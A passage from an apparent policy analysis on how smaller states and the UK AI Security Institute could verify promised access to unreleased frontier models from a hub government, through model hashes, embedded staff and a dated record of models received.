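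Most of the useful checks are possible if the developer consents, and some are hard to refuse on grounds of cost or secrecy. In their next memorandum, smaller states could ask for hashes and the right to compare them, and leave embedded staff for later. Even with embedded staff, the hub government could cut off access. Under an order like the one in June, a Canadian official embedded at Anthropic would have lost access to the restricted models along with the company's own foreign employees.

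The hub government's own promises are the hardest to verify. The White House's September request about UK AISI was private, and so was any decision to withdraw it. Asked about access in October, Kanishka Narayan said he was "very confident" because of "the conversations we've had". British officials had no published text to hold Washington to. Their best evidence was whether the next unreleased model arrived. UK AISI would therefore benefit from keeping a dated record of each model it receives and sharing it with its partners.
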